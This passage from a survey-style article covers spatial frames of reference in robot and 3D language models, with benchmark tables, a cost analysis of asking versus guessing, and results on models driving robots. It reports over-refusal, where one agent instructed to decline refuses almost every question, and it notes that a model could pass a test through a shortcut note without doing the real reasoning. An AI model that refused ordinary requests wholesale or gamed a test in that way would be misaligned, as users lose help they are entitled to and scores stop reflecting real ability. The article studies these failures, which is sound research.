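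A robot's body adds its own frames of reference. In a case from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5 had to plan a movement in the frame of the robot's left gripper. The correct move was backward, but GPT-5 selected forward, which in that frame leads into a cup.

### Tests of spatial reference for robots

The most useful robot test for 3D language models, *RoboSpatial* (Song, Blukis and colleagues, 2024), reports separate scores for each frame of reference. It has about three million questions, generated from 5,000 scans and a million images. They ask whether a relation such as "left of" holds, whether an object would fit somewhere, and where there is free space. Each question specifies whether to use the frame of the camera, an object or the world. If the three kinds of question are equally common, guessing would score about a third, because it would get about half of the yes/no questions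 right and almost none of the free-space questions.

The table shows percent accuracy on indoor scenes before and after fine-tuning on the dataset. LEO and 3D-LLM take 3D input, and the others work from images.

| Model | Camera's frame | Object's frame | World frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 28.9 → 60.7 | 38.3 → 52.1 | 45.6 → 76.5 |
| LEO | 46.9 → 68.1 | 30.6 → 71.6 | 48.2 → 79.6 |
| VILA | 55.9 → 74.3 | 40.5 → 57.8 | 32.9 → 62.3 |
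| SpaceLLaVA | 40.6 → 78.5 | 36.0 → 60.6 | 30.1 → 64.3 |
| RoboPoint | 41.9 → 76.4 | 36.2 → 58.3 | 40.7 → 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 52.9 | 38.7 | 56.3 |

After fine-tuning, the two 3D models do worse than the image-based ones in the camera's frame. Song and colleagues suspect that the 3D models lack a way to take in a perspective, and their set-up supports this. They described the viewpoint to these models by adding a phrase that named the anchor, such as "I am facing the bed", which fits both A and B. LEO also received the picture and did better in this frame than 3D-LLM.

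Song and colleagues say that 3D models also lag in the object's frame, but LEO scores 71.6% there, 11 points above the best image-based model. Directions in that frame don't depend on an observer, and a scan shows which way a chair faces. LEO can evidently learn a frame when its input determines the answer.

The advantage of 3D input did not carry over to new homes. On 350 questions about rooms recorded with a phone's camera and depth sensor, the fine-tuned LEO got 64% of the relation questions right, while the fine-tuned image-based models got 66% to 79%. LEO had trained on scans much like those in the first test, and a single depth picture covers far less of a room than a full scan. A robot in an unfamiliar house also has only partial views of rooms it wasn't trained on.

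In other tests, the model must pick a point for a robot to reach for. *RoboRefer* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a picture with a depth map and outputs one point. The paper's benchmark, RefSpatial-Bench, has 100 pictures in which the model must locate an object and 100 in which it must find a place to put one. Of these, 77 use combinations of spatial relations that were not in RoboRefer's training. The table shows the percentage of points that fall in the right region.

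| Model | Locating | Placing | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPoint | 22.9 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Molmo-72B | 45.8 | 14.7 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.0 | 24.2 | 27.1 |
| RoboRefer, supervised training only | 47.0 | 48.0 | 33.8 |
| RoboRefer, with reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 54.0 | 41.6 |

RoboRefer's lead is small for locating objects and large for placing them, a task its training data cover extensively. On the new combinations, reinforcement learning raised the number of correct pictures by only six out of 77. The depth encoder contributed more, since a version without it averaged 40% instead of 53%. RefSpatial-Bench mixes frames of reference and doesn't score them separately.

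On real robots, RoboRefer completed 80% of attempts at a task that required finding the mug nearest the camera, picking up the hamburger closest to that mug and putting it down in front of a teddy bear. It completed 60% at a longer task with apples and cups. Two earlier systems completed none. These percentages could come from as few as five attempts per task. In a single demonstration, Zhou and colleagues applied the rotation test to an object by turning the bear 90 degrees, and the robot correctly moved the drop-off point to the bear's new front.

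Newer models for robots still have trouble choosing the frame of reference. According to the *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026), RoboBrain2.5 defaulted to the camera's right when told to point to free space "to the right of the chair". Explaining how to convert between the frames did not reliably help.

A's request is closest to the task in *Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026). Given several views and a sentence, a model must work out the speaker's viewpoint from context and locate a target that may be out of sight. The task was difficult for the strongest models tested even when the prompt made the observer explicit, so choosing the right person's frame is not the only obstacle. Breaking the spatial reasoning into explicit steps improved the results.

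### Moving, asking or declining

The robot can drive round the wardrobe to see what is behind it, but to find out which of two lamps A means, it has to look at A or ask. Suppose a wrong delivery wastes 60 seconds and a question takes five. If p is the chance that the robot's best guess is right, asking saves time on average when (1 − p) × 60 is more than 5, or when p is below about 92%. With two equally likely lamps, p is 50%, so the robot should ask.

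Incomplete requests are common. Wu and colleagues had 50 people watch recordings of homes and write 500 questions for a robot, and 32.4% of the questions lacked information needed for an answer. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom declined to answer when several objects matched the description, so a robot that relied on it would usually fetch one of the lamps if asked for "the lamp" in a room with several.

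They also measured the effect on navigation, using an agent that explores a building until it can answer a question. For 184 questions, they wrote ambiguous versions with the same target. The agent reached the target in 77.2% of runs with the clear questions and 61.4% with the ambiguous ones. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a robot sent to "the pillow" can fail by going to another pillow that fits equally well. With the ambiguous questions, the agent looked around more, processing 43% more frames, but its average path grew by only 7%. Of 100 successful trips, 44 became longer and 40 became shorter.

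Telling a model that it may decline is a crude remedy. With a general instruction to that effect, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. With more detailed instructions, an exploring agent called HM-EQA declined almost everything. A home robot that did the same would question its user about almost every errand. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. With it, Qwen3-VL-32B declined 21.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 31.3%.

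These models date from 2025 or earlier. When told to decline, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did so far more selectively on the physics videos in *TRAPSBench*, so newer models may need less help.

Training can also teach a 3D language model to ask which object is meant. When a question named only a type of object and the room contained several of that type, the released SceneCOT responded acceptably 7% of the time, compared with 62% for the version that Zhao and colleagues trained with HORN. They also ran a test using only the points visible to one observer, which is closer to a robot's situation. In that test, HORN scored 58.4% over all challenge questions, compared with 75.1% with the full scan.

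The right response also depends on what the robot can do. Wu and colleagues count declining to answer as correct when someone asks what is in a closed box, because their agents can only look, but a robot with an arm could open the box.

### Do better answers make a better robot?

The repairs in the previous section raise models' question-answering scores. Song and colleagues tested whether such improvements carry over to controlling a robot arm. In their tests, the model answered yes/no questions or chose a point on a table, and a separate planner moved the arm.

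| Model | RoboSpatial questions, before → after training | Robot trials, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.3% → 60.5% | 23.7% → 52.6% |
| RoboPoint | 38.9% → 70.6% | 44.7% → 46.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT and RoboPoint both gained about 30 points on the questions, but only LLaVA-NeXT improved clearly on the robot. None of the six models tested on the robot was a 3D language model, and a little over 200 queries were split among them, so RoboPoint's gain of 1.5 points could come from a single trial. A two-pixel error in the image moved the arm's target by 5 to 10 centimetres, enough to miss a small object even when the model interpreted the instruction correctly.

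In *VLM4VLA* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a closer connection, in which the image-based model controls the arm directly. They added one learned token to the model's input and used a small network to turn that token's final vector into a short series of movements. They then trained the whole model on robot demonstrations. Because they treated every model the same way, differences in control should come from the models themselves.

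The table gives results in three simulators. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five, and the others are success rates in percent.

| Model | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Paligemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Models that scored higher on general picture questions did better on Calvin, but these scores had no such link to results on the other two benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, was worst on Calvin and best on SimplerEnv.

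Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on extra robot-related tasks, such as pointing, judging distances and predicting depth, before training it to control robots. Training on one set of spatial questions raised the 3-billion-parameter version's VSI-Bench score by about 15%. On Calvin, none of the extra training improved control, and most of it made control slightly worse.

Their explanation is that the image encoder's features suit answering in words but lack the detail needed for movement. To test this, they trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then froze its encoder for the robot training. Success on SimplerEnv was 45.7% when the photograph training had updated both the encoder and the language model, 28.0% when it had updated only the language model, and 27.6% without it.

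Spatial training could still be useful for robots despite this finding. The robot training changes every weight again, so it may erase some of what the model learned from the questions. SimplerEnv's tasks are picking up a carrot, an eggplant or a spoon and stacking cubes, all of which a model could do without understanding "on my right". Spatial training is more likely to help when the instruction depends on spatial language and a planner handles the movement, as in Song and colleagues' trials.

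Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Embodied3DBench* and also found them fairly good at relations between objects but poor at predicting where to grip something or what path to follow. However, the benchmark defines left and right by position in the picture and leaves out heavily hidden objects, so the good scores on relations don't show that the models could handle A's request.

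### General models that drive robots

Models are quickly getting better at the control part of the problem. In November 2026, general language models took the first two places in the robot-control index of Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model designed for robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model did better at finding a hidden marker pen, among other tasks.

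A model's success depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive the joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small real-robot test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts at one task when it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task when it controlled the robot from camera images.

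The broadest test with a humanoid is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controls a simulated robot with 29 joints and a head camera. The model practises each task in five scenes, then attempts it in ten new ones, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor belt tasks. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

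These successes show that the strongest models can relate a camera's view to the robot's own body well enough to press the right keys, which is good evidence against a general inability to handle space. But none of the nine goals that involve handling objects, such as "Carry the box from the table to the shelf" and "Water every potted plant with the kettle", mentions a speaker's left or right, so a model can succeed using only the robot's own frame of reference. The failures with laundry and dishes are equally weak evidence about language, because the instructions were clear and the handling was difficult.

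The same simulator could test spatial language if it also had two identical lamps, a wardrobe and a figure who says "bring me the lamp on my right". If the figure moves from A's place to B's while the robot and the wording stay the same, the robot should fetch the other lamp. If A turns 90 degrees to the left, both lamps are on A's right, and the robot should ask which one A means.

The score should depend on which lamp the robot picks up. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) found that a robot can produce the requested arrangement by moving the wrong object, so checking only the final arrangement would count some mistakes as successes. The speaker would also have to change sides during the practice scenes. Otherwise a model could write itself a note to take the lamp on the left of the picture and pass without working out where the speaker was standing.
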